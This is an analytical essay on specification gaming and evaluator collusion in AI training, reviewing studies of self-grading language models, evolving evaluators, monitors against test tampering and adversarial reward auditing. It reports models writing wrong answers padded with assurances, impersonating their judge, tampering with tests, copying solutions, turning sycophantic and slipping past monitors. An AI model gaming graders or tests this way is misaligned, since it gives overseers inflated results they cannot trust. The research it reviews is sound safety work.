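Cartlidge illustrates collusion with two populations of chess players in which everyone deliberately loses when playing black. Each player is then sure to win half of its games, the same share that two evenly matched sides would get by playing well. This equilibrium is fragile because a player that tries with both colours still wins every game as white and may win some as black. It lasts only if the players are too weak to gain anything by trying as black, or if opponents retaliate.

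In the trenches of the First World War, the same units faced each other for long periods, so each side could retaliate against the other. Cartlidge recounts how both sides avoided unnecessary killing by firing at predictable times and holding fire at mealtimes. Officers ended this restraint by rotating the troops and ordering raids.

When an evaluator gains from approving work, it and the candidate can keep colluding without threats, because the evaluator loses points if it becomes stricter and the candidate earns no more by doing better work.

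The same score curve can appear when the evaluator receives no reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a language model on the GSM8K arithmetic problems without using the correct answers. An evaluator read each problem and solution and answered "Is the answer correct?" The model's reward was the log probability that the evaluator would answer yes.

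In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B-Base was both the candidate and the evaluator. It wrote the solutions and graded them with its current weights, so every update to the candidate also changed the evaluator. The updates made highly graded solutions more likely but didn't directly reward more generous grading, so any drift in the grading was a side effect. At first, accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, and over six runs it stayed close to the accuracy of models trained with the correct answers.

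Rentschler and Roberts then kept training long after accuracy had levelled off. The reward kept rising, but accuracy fell sharply, as the model had learned to write wrong solutions that it would itself judge correct. Its solutions had become formulaic, repeating the final answer many times or offering empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

Evaluator drift can't fully explain the decline, because accuracy also peaked and then fell with two evaluators that never changed, SmolLM3 and Gemma 3. A panel that averaged the live model's scores with those of three frozen models gave a smoother reward but the same late collapse, because the candidate found wrong solutions that most of the panel approved. Rotating the judges would probably not have helped much either if they shared this weakness. The long self-graded run and the panel both included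 the live evaluator, so they don't show how much its drift contributed to the decline.

Giving the evaluator, but not the candidate, the correct answers to a few problems did help. When 10% of the evaluator's prompts included the correct answer, accuracy stayed stable throughout the extended training, and with 1% it declined only slightly.

It is surprising that 1% was nearly enough. In the inspection game, a candidate that earns 0.9 from honest work needs a checking rate of 10% to deter it. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the known answers anchor the evaluator's idea of correctness, but the logarithm in the reward may explain much of the effect. Suppose the evaluator gives a yes probability of 0.98 to a correct solution and 0.99 to a wrong one full of assurances, but only 0.01 to the wrong one when it knows the answer. The average rewards are then:

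| Share of prompts with known answers | Correct solution | Wrong solution with assurances |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.020 | −0.010 |
| 1% | −0.020 | −0.056 |
| 10% | −0.020 | −0.470 |

With no known answers the exploit is slightly ahead, and with 1% known it is clearly behind, because the penalty for getting caught once is far larger than the gain from an undetected exploit. If the reward were the probability itself, the exploit would still be ahead at 1%, by 0.9802 to 0.98. These probabilities are invented, but rerunning the experiment with that reward would test the explanation. Checking was also easy in the experiment, because every GSM8K answer is a single number and an evaluator given that number only has to compare it with the candidate's.

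## Keeping old opponents and outside standards in the evaluation

The known answers that stabilized Rentschler and Roberts's self-grading model came from outside the contest between the model and its grader. A designer can also score candidates against opponents from earlier rounds. An archive of these opponents helps prevent forgetting and cycling, because an exploit that an old evaluator caught continues to score low. An anchor is a standard from outside the contest, such as human labels or executable tests, that the designer uses to check the evaluators. It helps keep them from drifting away from the designer's aim. An archive can't replace an anchor, because the old evaluators may all share a flaw.

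### The hall of fame

Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew introduced the best-known kind of archive, the hall of fame, in 1997. After each generation, the algorithm stores a copy of the best individual on each side. New individuals then play stored opponents, either alongside current ones or instead of them. An individual that gives up an older skill to beat current opponents loses points against the stored opponents that tested that skill.

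Even so, robots that Nolfi and Floreano evolved against such an archive could lose to robots that had evolved without one. Simione and Nolfi suggest that having to beat an ever longer list of old opponents can trap both sides in a local optimum early, after which the archive fills up with near-copies of a few strategies and the robots overfit to them.

A large archive also reacts slowly to new exploits. Suppose it holds 10,000 champions, one per generation, and each candidate meets ten of them at random. The latest 100 champions make up 1% of the archive, so about 90% of candidates meet none of them. If only those 100 can detect a new exploit, the exploit will keep spreading for a long time.

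### Best responses to the past

Fictitious play, an older idea from game theory, uses the past in a similar way. Each side counts the other's past moves, assumes the other will continue with the same frequencies, and chooses the best response. In the game with two exploits and one guard, suppose the candidate starts with exploit 1, the evaluator starts by guarding against it, and both break ties by choosing number 1.

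| Rounds played | Share of rounds with exploit 1 | Share of rounds guarding against it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 30% |
| 100 | 52% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 50.5% | 48.3% |

Both averages approach the equilibrium value of one half, but play still cycles, and each cycle is longer than the last. Near round 1,000, the candidate uses exploit 1 for 89 consecutive rounds.

Lanctot and colleagues extended this approach to agents that need neural networks to represent their behaviour, in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Their algorithm, the policy-space response oracle, has five steps:

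1. Give each player one policy, which acts at random.
2. Play every stored policy of one player against every stored policy of the other, and record the average payoffs in a table.
3. Treat the table as a small game and choose a mixture of stored policies for each player, for example the equilibrium mixture.
4. Train a new policy for each player against opponents drawn from the other player's mixture.
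5. Store the new policies and return to step 2.

The opponents stay fixed during step 4, so the learner's environment doesn't change while it learns, and any reinforcement learning method will work. The mixture in step 3 determines how much weight older policies get. If the newest policy gets all the weight, each side responds only to its latest opponent. Weighting all stored policies equally gives a version of fictitious play.

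This choice can decide whether a candidate games its evaluator. Suppose the two-exploit game also has an honest option that earns 0.6. A candidate that trains only against the latest guard can always switch to the other exploit and earn 1. Against an even mixture of both guards, each exploit earns 0.5, so honest work is the best response. But with ten exploits and an even mixture of ten guards, each exploit earns 0.9, which is again more than honest work earns. An evaluator avoids this problem if it can run all its stored checks on every piece of work, as programmers do with regression tests, because the candidate can then use only exploits that no stored check catches.

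Filling the table in step 2 takes a lot of computation. With 50 policies on each side, it has 2,500 entries, and storing one more policy on each side adds 101. With three players and 50 policies each, it has 125,000 entries.

Memory also doesn't help the two sides reach the better of two equilibria. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (Shi, Xie and Li, 2025) tested several methods on rock-paper-scissors and on Stag Hunt, which, like the game of careful work and hard tests, has a good and a mediocre stable outcome. In rock-paper-scissors with three moves, the response oracle finished very close to the equilibrium, while an evolution strategy without memory moved away from it. In Stag Hunt, the averages imply that the response oracle reached the good outcome in about 7 of 30 runs and fictitious play in about 14. The strategy without memory reached it almost every time.

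Shi and colleagues propose scoring each individual partly against the current population and partly against a long-lived reference opponent, which the algorithm replaces only cautiously. Their method did well in both games. In Stag Hunt, however, the same kind of evolution strategy did equally well without the reference opponent, so the result there can't be attributed to it.

### How many tests are enough

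Archives grow with every generation, but a much smaller set of tests may preserve all the information in them. In 2004, Edwin de Jong and Jordan Pollack showed how small such a set can be for any group of candidates. They treated each test as a separate objective instead of averaging the results. A set of tests is complete if, for every pair of candidates A and B, it includes a test that A passes and B fails whenever such a test is possible.

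One test for each ordered pair is enough, so n candidates never need more than

n(n − 1)

tests, however many tests are possible. They often need far fewer. The three-item sorting network and the three faulty versions that lack one of its comparisons give an example:

| Network | Input 1, 0, 0 | Input 1, 1, 0 | Input 0, 1, 0 | Other five inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | sorts | sorts | sorts | sorts |
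| Without the first comparison | fails | sorts | sorts | sorts |
| Without the middle comparison | fails | fails | fails | sorts |
| Without the last comparison | sorts | fails | sorts | sorts |

The two inputs 1, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 0 are enough to preserve every difference between these four networks, although the bound allows twelve tests. They don't preserve the average scores, since the network without the middle comparison sorts five of the eight inputs but neither of these two.

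A set of tests is complete only for the candidates it was built for. Suppose mutation produces a network that compares positions 1 and 3, then 2 and 3. It sorts both stored inputs correctly and fails only on 1, 0, 1, so the set needs that input as a third test. De Jong's *The Incremental Pareto-Coevolution Archive* proposes an archive that keeps up with new candidates and tests. It can accept any improvement it detects, and it never gets worse. Earlier methods that guaranteed against getting worse either covered only special cases or had entry conditions so strict that they could stall.

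Researchers can measure how accurate an evolving test set is if the problem is small enough to run every possible test. *A Comparison of Evaluation Methods in Coevolution* (Yo and de Jong, 2019) used a majority problem of that size to compare four evaluation methods, partly by how closely candidates' scores during evolution correlated with their scores on all possible cases.

Simione and Nolfi object that treating tests as separate objectives works only when outcomes are deterministic, and that it often requires too many objectives for a practical search. With a noisy judge, luck alone will sometimes make one candidate pass a test that another fails, and the set will preserve that difference too. De Jong and Pollack's construction, like Jaśkowski and Krawiec's method, also can't distinguish a flawed test from a good one.

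### Four methods on the same task

Stefano Nolfi and Paolo Pagliuca compared archives with an alternative in *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025). Simulated predator robots chased prey robots in a walled arena three metres square for up to 1,000 time steps. A predator scored more the sooner it touched the prey, and the prey's score was one minus the predator's. Nolfi and Pagliuca let the prey's wheels turn slightly faster to keep the contest balanced.

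They tested four methods:

- Archive is a hall of fame. Each robot faces ten opponents drawn at random from the champions of all earlier generations.
- Maxsolve* limits the archive to 25,000 opponents and removes those that do no better than another member against opponents from any period.
- Archive* evolves ten separate populations on each side, which all add champions to one shared archive.
- Generalist is Simione and Nolfi's method, which has no archive but trains robots against ten opponents and selects them on their results against all 80.

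Each method had ten runs of 75 billion evaluation steps. Afterwards, the best predator from each of the 40 runs competed against the best prey from every run. The table gives the average scores.

| Method | Predators | Prey |
|---|---|---|
| Archive | 0.282 | 0.511 |
| Maxsolve* | 0.335 | 0.552 |
| Archive* | 0.415 | 0.613 |
| Generalist | 0.572 | 0.720 |

The Generalist robots were significantly better than all the others on both sides. Archive* was significantly better than Archive with the same total amount of computation, which suggests that variety among the stored opponents matters. Pruning the archive made no significant difference.

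Nolfi and Pagliuca also divided each run into ten phases and tested robots from each phase against opponents from all the others. Robots made progress overall under all four methods, but only Generalist produced improvement in every phase, and under the other methods robots sometimes got worse. Even the archives did not fully prevent forgetting. The final Archive robots did steadily better the older their opponents were, but only as far back as four phases, even though they had trained against opponents from the whole run.

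Every version in the comparison has an archive or a filter, so it doesn't measure how much an archive helps. Simione and Nolfi's earlier study did include a version with neither, which made no lasting progress, but that study used a different evolutionary algorithm and tested no archives. The comparison also covers only one task, and one of the researchers had helped to invent the winning method. Even so, ten runs per method and tests against opponents from other runs make it much stronger evidence than most experiments in this field.

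The winning method uses one set of opponents to train a robot and another to decide whether to keep it. A robot that has only learned the quirks of its ten training opponents will probably do badly against the other 70. The same rule would be easy to apply to language models by training against some judges and selecting with others. But all 80 opponents come from the same arms race and can share a weakness. One Generalist predator did well against most prey but spun harmlessly on the spot when a certain prey moved back and forth.

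### Replacing evaluators according to an anchor

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) adds an anchor to a contest between agents and evaluators. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Practical versions test each change instead. In this one, a language model edits the code and prompts of both agents and evaluators, while the weights of their underlying models stay the same. The search keeps every edited version in an archive and selects from it which ones to edit or test further.

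The candidates write computer code, scientific papers or mathematical proofs. The evaluators review or grade this work. Their anchors are collections of work with known verdicts, such as papers that human reviewers accepted or rejected, proofs that people graded, and software patches that either passed or failed their tests. The search proceeds in epochs:

1. It freezes one evaluator, which scores all candidates for the whole epoch.
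2. Meanwhile, it develops challengers and scores them on the anchor.
3. At the end of the epoch, the challenger with the highest estimated anchor score replaces the frozen evaluator, but only if it beats that evaluator's score. A tie leaves the old evaluator in place.
4. After a replacement, the search erases every score that depended on the old evaluator. It keeps all the candidates and any scores that came from executable tests.

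Freezing the evaluator makes candidates within an epoch comparable. Erasing the old scores matters because they reflect a different standard. If they were kept, a candidate that a lenient reviewer approved 40 times out of 50 would stay ahead of a better one that a strict reviewer approved 30 times out of 50. When Iacob and colleagues left out erasure, the outdated scores accumulated, replacements stopped, and the search kept returning to the same candidates.

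Erasing scores means repeating some evaluations. The search limits this by doubling the number of evaluations between checkpoints each time, so a search with B evaluations has to redo at most 2B. Most of the searches used 12,288 evaluations, so they had to redo at most 24,576. Redoing all earlier scores after every evaluation would take about 75 million evaluations.

### What the anchor guarantees

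Let Q be an evaluator's exact score on the anchor, and suppose the search's estimate of Q is never wrong by more than η. The new evaluator has the highest estimate, so its estimate is at least as high as the old one's. Its exact score can be at most η below its estimate, and the old evaluator's exact score can be at most η above its own. Therefore

Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η

Iacob and colleagues give no value for η. If it were 0.02, an evaluator with an anchor score of 0.80 could be replaced by one scoring as low as 0.76. One of their searches replaced its code reviewer 11 times, and at that η, 11 replacements could lower the anchor score by up to 0.44 in total. If the search instead runs every evaluator on every anchor item and compares the exact scores, η is zero and each replacement must raise the score.

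An η of 0.02 may also be optimistic. The search ranks evaluators by a cautious estimate of their accuracy, the 5th percentile of a probability distribution based on their right and wrong answers. An evaluator with 80 right answers out of 100 gets about 0.73, which is 0.07 below its observed accuracy. This keeps an evaluator from winning on a lucky start, since one with 9 right out of 10 gets only 0.64. If all evaluators have answered similar numbers of items, their discounts are also similar and largely cancel out.

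### How much evidence the searches provide

Iacob and colleagues compare their method with the same kind of search using fixed evaluators. On DeepSWE, a set of demanding programming tasks, the best coder from their search passed 23 of the 28 held-out tasks (82.1%), and the best from the fixed-evaluator search passed 21 (75.0%). Each result comes from one search.

| Task and measure | Evolving evaluators | Fixed evaluators | Held-out test | Searches per method |
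|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, share passed | 82.1% | 75.0% | 28 tasks | 1 |
| Polyglot programming, share passed | 71.7% | 69.9% | 166 tasks | 1 |
| Papers, share that automated reviewers accepted | 40.5% | 21.8% | 100 papers | 1 |
| Proofs, average grade out of 7 | 4.33 | 3.73 | 20 problems | 1 |
| Reward design, robot's jump height score | 0.365 | 0.306 | 30 trials | 5 |

A coder with an 80% chance of passing each of 28 tasks will often pass two more or two fewer than expected, so chance alone could explain the difference on DeepSWE. On Polyglot the gap is three tasks. Repeating either search could also produce a better or worse coder, and a single run doesn't show how much the results vary. Only the last comparison repeats the search, and its method changed the training tasks, not the evaluator, by adding obstacles to the robot's path.

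Iacob and colleagues' own analysis gives another reason to doubt that the evolving reviewer produced the gain on DeepSWE. Every reviewer before the last approved nearly all patches, whether or not they passed their tests, and so gave the search almost no signal. The last reviewer did separate good patches from bad ones, but it took over long after the search had created the winning coder. The gain seems more likely to have been a side effect of attempts to improve the reviewer. Of the accepted patches that changed code, 83% changed code that the coder and reviewer shared, so those attempts may also have improved the coder.

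An experiment on proofs better isolates the effect of replacing the grader. In the control, the graders also evolved, but the search never used them to score the provers. The full method's grader agreed with human grades on 67.3% of items, compared with 65.7% in the control. The full method's best prover scored 3.60 out of 7, compared with 3.05 in the control. The uncertainty ranges overlap widely in both comparisons.

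The result on papers is larger, but automated reviewers judged all the papers, and one of the four reviewers came from the same search as the winning writer. Without that reviewer, the acceptance rates are about 44% and 26%, so the writer didn't succeed only by suiting its own reviewer. But no human expert read the papers, so the rise could still be score inflation that works on automated reviewers in general.

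### Reviewers that favour machine-written papers

The best reviewer from the baseline search accepted 45% of the human-written papers in the held-out set, but 64% to 86% of the machine-written papers, depending on the writer. Iacob and colleagues call this self-preference because the reviewer and the writers run on the same language model.

To correct it, they added an adversarial pool. After each replacement, the machine-written papers that the old reviewer had accepted go into the pool, and the next reviewer earns points for rejecting them. A reviewer's score becomes

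½ × accuracy on good anchor papers + ¼ × accuracy on bad anchor papers + ¼ × share of the pool rejected

A reviewer that rejects everything scores 0.5, and so does one that accepts everything. To do better, it has to discriminate.

| Reviewer | Accuracy on human papers | Human papers accepted | Machine papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best from the baseline search | 88% | 45% | 64–86% |
| After the correction | 80% | 32% | 10–31% |

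The corrected reviewer accepted 32% of human papers, 29% to 31% of papers from the new method's writers, and only 10% of papers from the baseline's writer. Its accuracy was 80%, compared with 84% for the reviewer it replaced in its own search and 88% for the baseline reviewer. These figures again come from one search per method and 100 human papers.

The corrected reviewer lost accuracy almost entirely by rejecting good papers. Human reviewers had accepted half of the 100 papers. The corrected reviewer's accuracy and acceptance rate imply that it accepted 31 or 32 of those 50 and at most one of the others. The correction that stopped it favouring machine-written papers also made it stricter with all papers.

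Equal acceptance rates are also a questionable goal, because nobody measured whether the machine-written papers were as good as the human ones on average. If they were much worse, a reviewer with equal rates would still be too lenient towards them. The pool is based on the opposite assumption, since every machine paper that the old reviewer accepted counts as one that the new reviewer should reject.

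### A good anchor score with the wrong verdicts

The bound protects an evaluator's score on the anchor, which may differ from how well it judges the candidates' work, because the candidates change during the search while the anchor stays fixed. An exploit that appears in none of the anchor's items has no effect on Q, even if the candidates use it in everything they write. An exploit in 3% of the items can lower Q by at most 0.03. With η at 0.02, the bound would therefore allow the search to replace a sound evaluator with one that the exploit always fools.

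The paper reviewers show that this is a practical problem. The baseline's reviewer was the most accurate on human papers but accepted far too many machine-written ones. Choosing by anchor accuracy alone would have favored it over the corrected reviewer, 88% to 80%.

Iacob and colleagues accept much of this objection. They say that a weak or biased anchor lets evaluators drift, and that even a good one limits evaluators to its own standard of judgement. They respond by adding other objectives to the anchor, as they did with the adversarial pool.

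An imperfect anchor can still be much better than none. Candidates can't influence its labels, so an evaluator can't raise its score on the anchor by approving whatever they produce. When Iacob and colleagues kept the paper reviewer fixed in a smaller experiment, it ended up accepting all 75 of the writer's validation papers and was right on 78% of the anchor. When they allowed the reviewer to be replaced, the final one was right on 91%.

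Improvement on the anchor can also carry over to judging the candidates' own work. On DeepSWE, Iacob and colleagues compared the last code reviewer with earlier ones on 337 patches from the search, using executable tests to determine which patches worked. The last reviewer accepted 19% of the failing patches, while its predecessors had accepted 85%. But it also accepted only 47% of the working patches, down from 89%. The average of its accuracy on working and failing patches rose from 52% to 64%, though many of its verdicts were still wrong.

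Testing evaluators on current work in this way addresses the objection more directly than the bound does. A designer could regularly ask people to label a sample of the candidates' latest output and add it to the anchor. Rentschler and Roberts's known answers had this advantage because they applied to the problems the model was solving. But fresh labels take time and money, and even experts make mistakes when labeling long proofs or research papers.

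### Checks that stay out of training

An anchor can become less reliable if the search uses it too often. Suppose 50 evaluators each have a true accuracy of 80%, and a designer tests them on 100 items. The top scorer will get about 89 right by luck alone. Choosing it raises the anchor score by about 9 points without improving accuracy, and further rounds of selection on the same items can inflate the score again. Iacob and colleagues therefore kept a separate set of test items that the search never saw, used only to measure the final agents.

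The same argument applies to monitors that look for gaming. If training lowers the reward whenever a monitor raises an alarm, candidates can learn either to stop gaming or to game in ways the monitor misses, and the monitor raises fewer alarms in both cases. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it hides its models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write before answering, from automated graders during training, which leaves it available as a check outside the arms race.

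## Whether adaptive evaluators reduce specification gaming in language-model training

A monitor that stays out of training keeps its value as a check, but it does nothing to stop gaming while the candidate learns. The Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, recommends the opposite for language models that write code: put the monitor into training and revise it as the candidate changes. The team, which develops the Qwen models, relies on an argument with four premises:

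1. Every evaluator is only a proxy for what people want.
2. As candidates get stronger, they find the gaps between the proxy and the aim.
3. Updates to the evaluator can close the gaps that candidates have found.
4. Updates can keep pace with the candidates.

The team argues at length for the first two premises and concludes that "verification must co-evolve with the generator", their term for the candidate. But those two premises show only that a fixed evaluator will eventually fail. An adaptive evaluator does better only if the other two premises also hold.

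### Gaps, and candidates that find them

The Qwen Team supports the first premise partly by pointing out that people often can't say everything they want until a failure reveals what they left out. It also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether the program does what it should. The theorem covers all programs at once, so it doesn't rule out an exact check for a particular task, such as the one for sorting networks. The premise is therefore too strong as a universal claim, but it holds for most programming work, where people describe problems in ordinary language.

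In the team's own training tasks, good work can fail the evaluator's tests. The tasks come from GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to a piece of software. The candidate reads a description of a problem and repairs the code, and the evaluator runs the tests that came with the accepted change. Some of these tests check functions that the description never mentions, and others expect a typo from the original code. Some descriptions refer to private chats that the candidate can't read.

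The best evidence for the second premise comes from runs in which the evaluator never changed. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on two tasks. One was writing counselling replies, scored by a reward model trained on psychologists' preferences. The other was writing short stories, scored by a reward model trained on human preferences between stories. Both scores kept rising, while quality on separate benchmarks peaked and then fell. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", regardless of the prompt.

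In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics against a fixed, weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The model learned to add comments to its solutions that impersonated the judge. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions when training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them by 60%. Over the run, the judge's written verdicts shrank from 3,000 words to 500. When the researchers weakened the judge further by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its answers to under 50 words, the gaming began sooner.

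These runs show that more training uncovers more gaps and that a weaker judge fails earlier. They don't compare stronger and weaker candidates against the same evaluator, as the premise requires, but it would be surprising if more capable candidates had a harder time finding gaps.

### Penalising the exploits in use

Before adding a monitor, the Qwen Team tried to remove shortcuts from the environment. It deleted later changes from each project's history, since they might contain the answer, and cut off the network for tasks that didn't need it. It then looked at what a Qwen-Turbo model still did:

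| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 100% | 60.0% |
| Retrieving a copy of the solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Writing code to fit the visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Tampering with the tests | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Tampering with the evaluation program | 8.3% | 41.5% |

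The team infers that its precautions had reduced the advantage of several shortcuts, because attempts that used those shortcuts passed less often than average. This is weak evidence, since a model may resort to tampering when it is stuck, in which case the low pass rate reflects hard problems. Finding out whether a shortcut helps would require comparing attempts at the same problem. Retrieving the solution, at least, seems to have helped.

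The monitor records each attempt's commands, network use, opened files and final code, and compares them with a list of suspect patterns. A match lowers the reward. After each interval of training, a language model reviews a sample of attempts, mostly ones that passed the tests or triggered the monitor. The team then adds any new shortcut that recurs to the list.

With the monitor, the average share of attempts that passed the tests but triggered the monitor fell from 28.57% to 0.56%. The share that passed without triggering it rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

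| Benchmark | Flagged passes | Unflagged passes | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 41.4% → 0.7% | 36.5% → 65.0% | 77.8% → 65.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 23.8% → 0.8% | 50.7% → 66.3% | 74.5% → 67.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 20.6% → 0.1% | 33.4% → 50.3% | 54.0% → 50.4% |

The last column is the sum of the other two. The overall pass rate fell by an average of 7.7 percentage points, as one would expect if some of the earlier passes had depended on shortcuts. Unflagged passes, which the team calls "clean", rose by 20 points. The candidate may now solve problems that it used to cheat on, or it may have found shortcuts that the monitor doesn't recognise. Those would also count as clean, because the monitor that defines "clean" is the one the candidate trained against. If 5 of the 20 points came from new shortcuts, the table would look the same. One way to find out would be to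 run both candidates in a sealed environment with no network and no project history, where a candidate that had learned to solve the problems should lose little.

Baldo and colleagues also revised their evaluator during training, but judged the result by other means. In their method, Dynalize, a large language model called GLM 5.2 reads 32 recent responses every five training steps, together with their scores. It looks for flaws in responses that scored above the average for their prompt, and describes them as penalties. A second check discards any description that repeats an existing penalty, and at most one new penalty joins the list each time. A smaller model then checks every response against the whole list, and the reward becomes

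reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

A response that scores 1.4 and triggers two penalties ends up with 0.4, less than a plainer response that scores 0.7 and triggers none. The method drops a penalty once no sampled response triggers it.

The penalties reduced the habits they described. Replies that began with "Okay" became more common at the same rate as before until a penalty explicitly covered them. Rare habits vanished within a few steps, while the most common ones persisted at a low level until the end. The external benchmarks improved too:

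| Training | Counselling, best | Counselling, final | Stories, best | Stories, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The counselling scale runs from 1 to 6 and the story scale from 0 to 100. With the penalties, quality still declined from its peak, but by less than half as much as without them.

GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties and judged both benchmarks, so its scores could have favoured responses that avoided what it penalised. To test this, Baldo and colleagues had two other models rate the same counselling conversations. Both found a larger final advantage for Dynalize than GLM 5.2 had, 0.52 and 0.70 points against 0.43. Only GLM 5.2 judged the stories, so this check does not cover that result. About half of the counselling gain came from one of the benchmark's five criteria, which rates whether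 replies sound natural and avoid stock phrases. This is unsurprising, since the penalties targeted stock phrases. The other four criteria improved by 0.19 to 0.35 points each, so the benefit went beyond style.

Both experiments support the third premise, though the second provides much better evidence. Neither isolates the value of adaptation, because the baseline in each had no monitor or no penalties at all. A fixed list written before training might have achieved part of the gain.

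Changing the evaluator once is sometimes enough to reduce specification gaming. When the Qwen Team trained models to build web pages, judges that read the code and looked at screenshots gave higher scores to longer code, so the models learned to pad it. Training with a judge that clicked through each page in a real browser produced better pages on test tasks, and the code stayed about the same length. The improvement came from better evidence about the page rather than from revising the judge during training.

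### Retraining the reward model

Adding penalties corrects a flawed evaluator from outside without changing it. Baldo and colleagues tried teaching the reward model itself about the exploits in counselling. They made about 15,000 pairs of replies, in which one reply triggered no penalty and the other triggered at least one, and added them to the roughly 30,000 original training examples. The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one on test data (78.6% against 78.5%). When they trained a candidate on it without penalties, quality again rose and then fell while the score kept climbing.

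They say that the exploits found with the new model were mostly different, but their two lists overlap more than that suggests. Asking several questions at once appears in both under the same name, and both include repeating the patient's words at length and explaining the science behind an exercise, so some exploits evidently survived the retraining. Others were new, and one was almost the reverse of the old ones. Most of the original penalties were for padding, while the new list includes replies as short as "Night," so the retrained model may have overcorrected.

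How the pairs were built may explain the failure. The preferred reply in each pair had to score in the top quarter under the original reward model, and no psychologists compared the new pairs. The procedure therefore carried over any flaw in the original model that the penalties didn't cover. Fresh human labels might have worked better. One round of retraining also can't show what regular retraining would do.

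Retraining did help in another experiment. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained a separate model, the Hacker, to find exploits in a fixed reward model. They then retrained the reward model on the Hacker's output. A candidate trained with the retrained version gamed its code tests in 32.3% of cases, down from 56.9% with the original. Keeping the original reward model and adding a second evaluator reduced the rate more, to 18.4%.

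### Looking for exploits before the candidate does

The second evaluator, which Beigi and colleagues call the Auditor, is a small network that reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability A that a response is genuine. The Hacker's reward is the reward model's score plus 0.5 × log A, minus a KL penalty. The log term lowers this reward by about 0.05 when A is 0.9 and by about 1.15 when A is 0.1, so the Hacker gains most from exploits that the Auditor misses.

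The Auditor needs examples of exploits to learn from, but some of the Hacker's high-scoring responses are simply good. To pick out the suspicious ones, the researchers compare each with a pair of answers that people had already ranked. They calculate

S = (1 − C)G

G is how far the response outscores the preferred answer, divided by how far the preferred answer outscores the rejected one. C measures how closely the direction from the rejected answer to the response matches the direction from the rejected answer to the preferred one, in the reward model's internal space. If the rejected answer scores 1, the preferred one 2 and the Hacker's response 3, G is 1. If C is 0.9, the response resembles an even better answer and S is only 0.1. If C is 0.2, the high score comes from something else and S is 0.8.

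Beigi and colleagues took three precautions against cycling, which is a risk in such contests. After a warm-up, the Auditor learns only while the Hacker is fooling it, much like the discriminator in the chord-playing experiment. The Auditor also retrains on an archive of up to 1,000 older exploits that it still has trouble recognising. The Hacker faces a slowly moving average of past Auditors instead of the latest one. Shrinking the archive to 250 exploits raised the final candidate's rate of code gaming from 18.4% to 25.0%.

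The actual candidate trains in a second stage, on the reward model's score multiplied by a power of the Auditor's rating, A. In one test, the Auditor's ratings averaged 0.89 for genuine responses and 0.21 for exploitative ones. With a power of 2, a response rated 0.89 keeps 79% of its score, and one rated 0.21 keeps 4%. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and GPT-4 classified which programs gamed their tests.

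| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Code gaming | Held-out tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Reward model alone | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Stronger KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's output | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Reward model with Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

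Four other ways of improving the reward model left sycophancy at 44% to 50% and code gaming at 36% to 41%. The Auditor also did best on two other language models and on a third problem, overlong summaries. It nearly eliminated the rise in sycophancy, but code gaming remained almost five times as common as it was before reinforcement learning.

Beigi and colleagues attribute the Auditor's lead over retraining to the fact that it acts throughout training, whereas a candidate can eventually evade a one-time repair. But the Auditor doesn't change in the second stage, so it is just as much a one-time repair as the retrained reward model. It more likely does better because it uses information that the score discards and can cancel a high score altogether. They also expect the frozen Auditor to keep working because it has already faced a Hacker trained to evade it. But the candidate's reward also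 rises with A, so the candidate gains by evading the Auditor too. The experiment supports adapting an evaluator before training, against an opponent trained to evade it.

Such preparation works better when the practice exploits resemble the real ones. An Auditor trained on sycophancy and tested on overlong answers, or the reverse, ranked a genuine response and an exploitative one in the right order about 76% of the time. When either of these was paired with code gaming, in either direction, accuracy fell to between 55% and 62%, where guessing would give 50%. Gaming itself spread more easily. A Hacker trained only on code became more sycophantic by 22.5 percentage points, although it was never rewarded for sycophancy.

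Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, found the same limitation in a more controlled setting. They attacked a reward model by editing answers that people had rejected until they outscored the preferred ones, or by inserting an unrelated sentence to see whether the score rose. Their defence was to penalise the reward model in training whenever an altered text outscored the original, and to add small disturbances to its internal representation of words. They left one kind of attack out of the training:

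| Attack | Included in training | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelled, repeated or swapped words | Yes | 93.3% | 62.7% |
| Word swaps guided by the model's gradients | Yes | 95.3% | 64.7% |
| Word swaps suggested by another language model | No | 99.3% | 97.0% |
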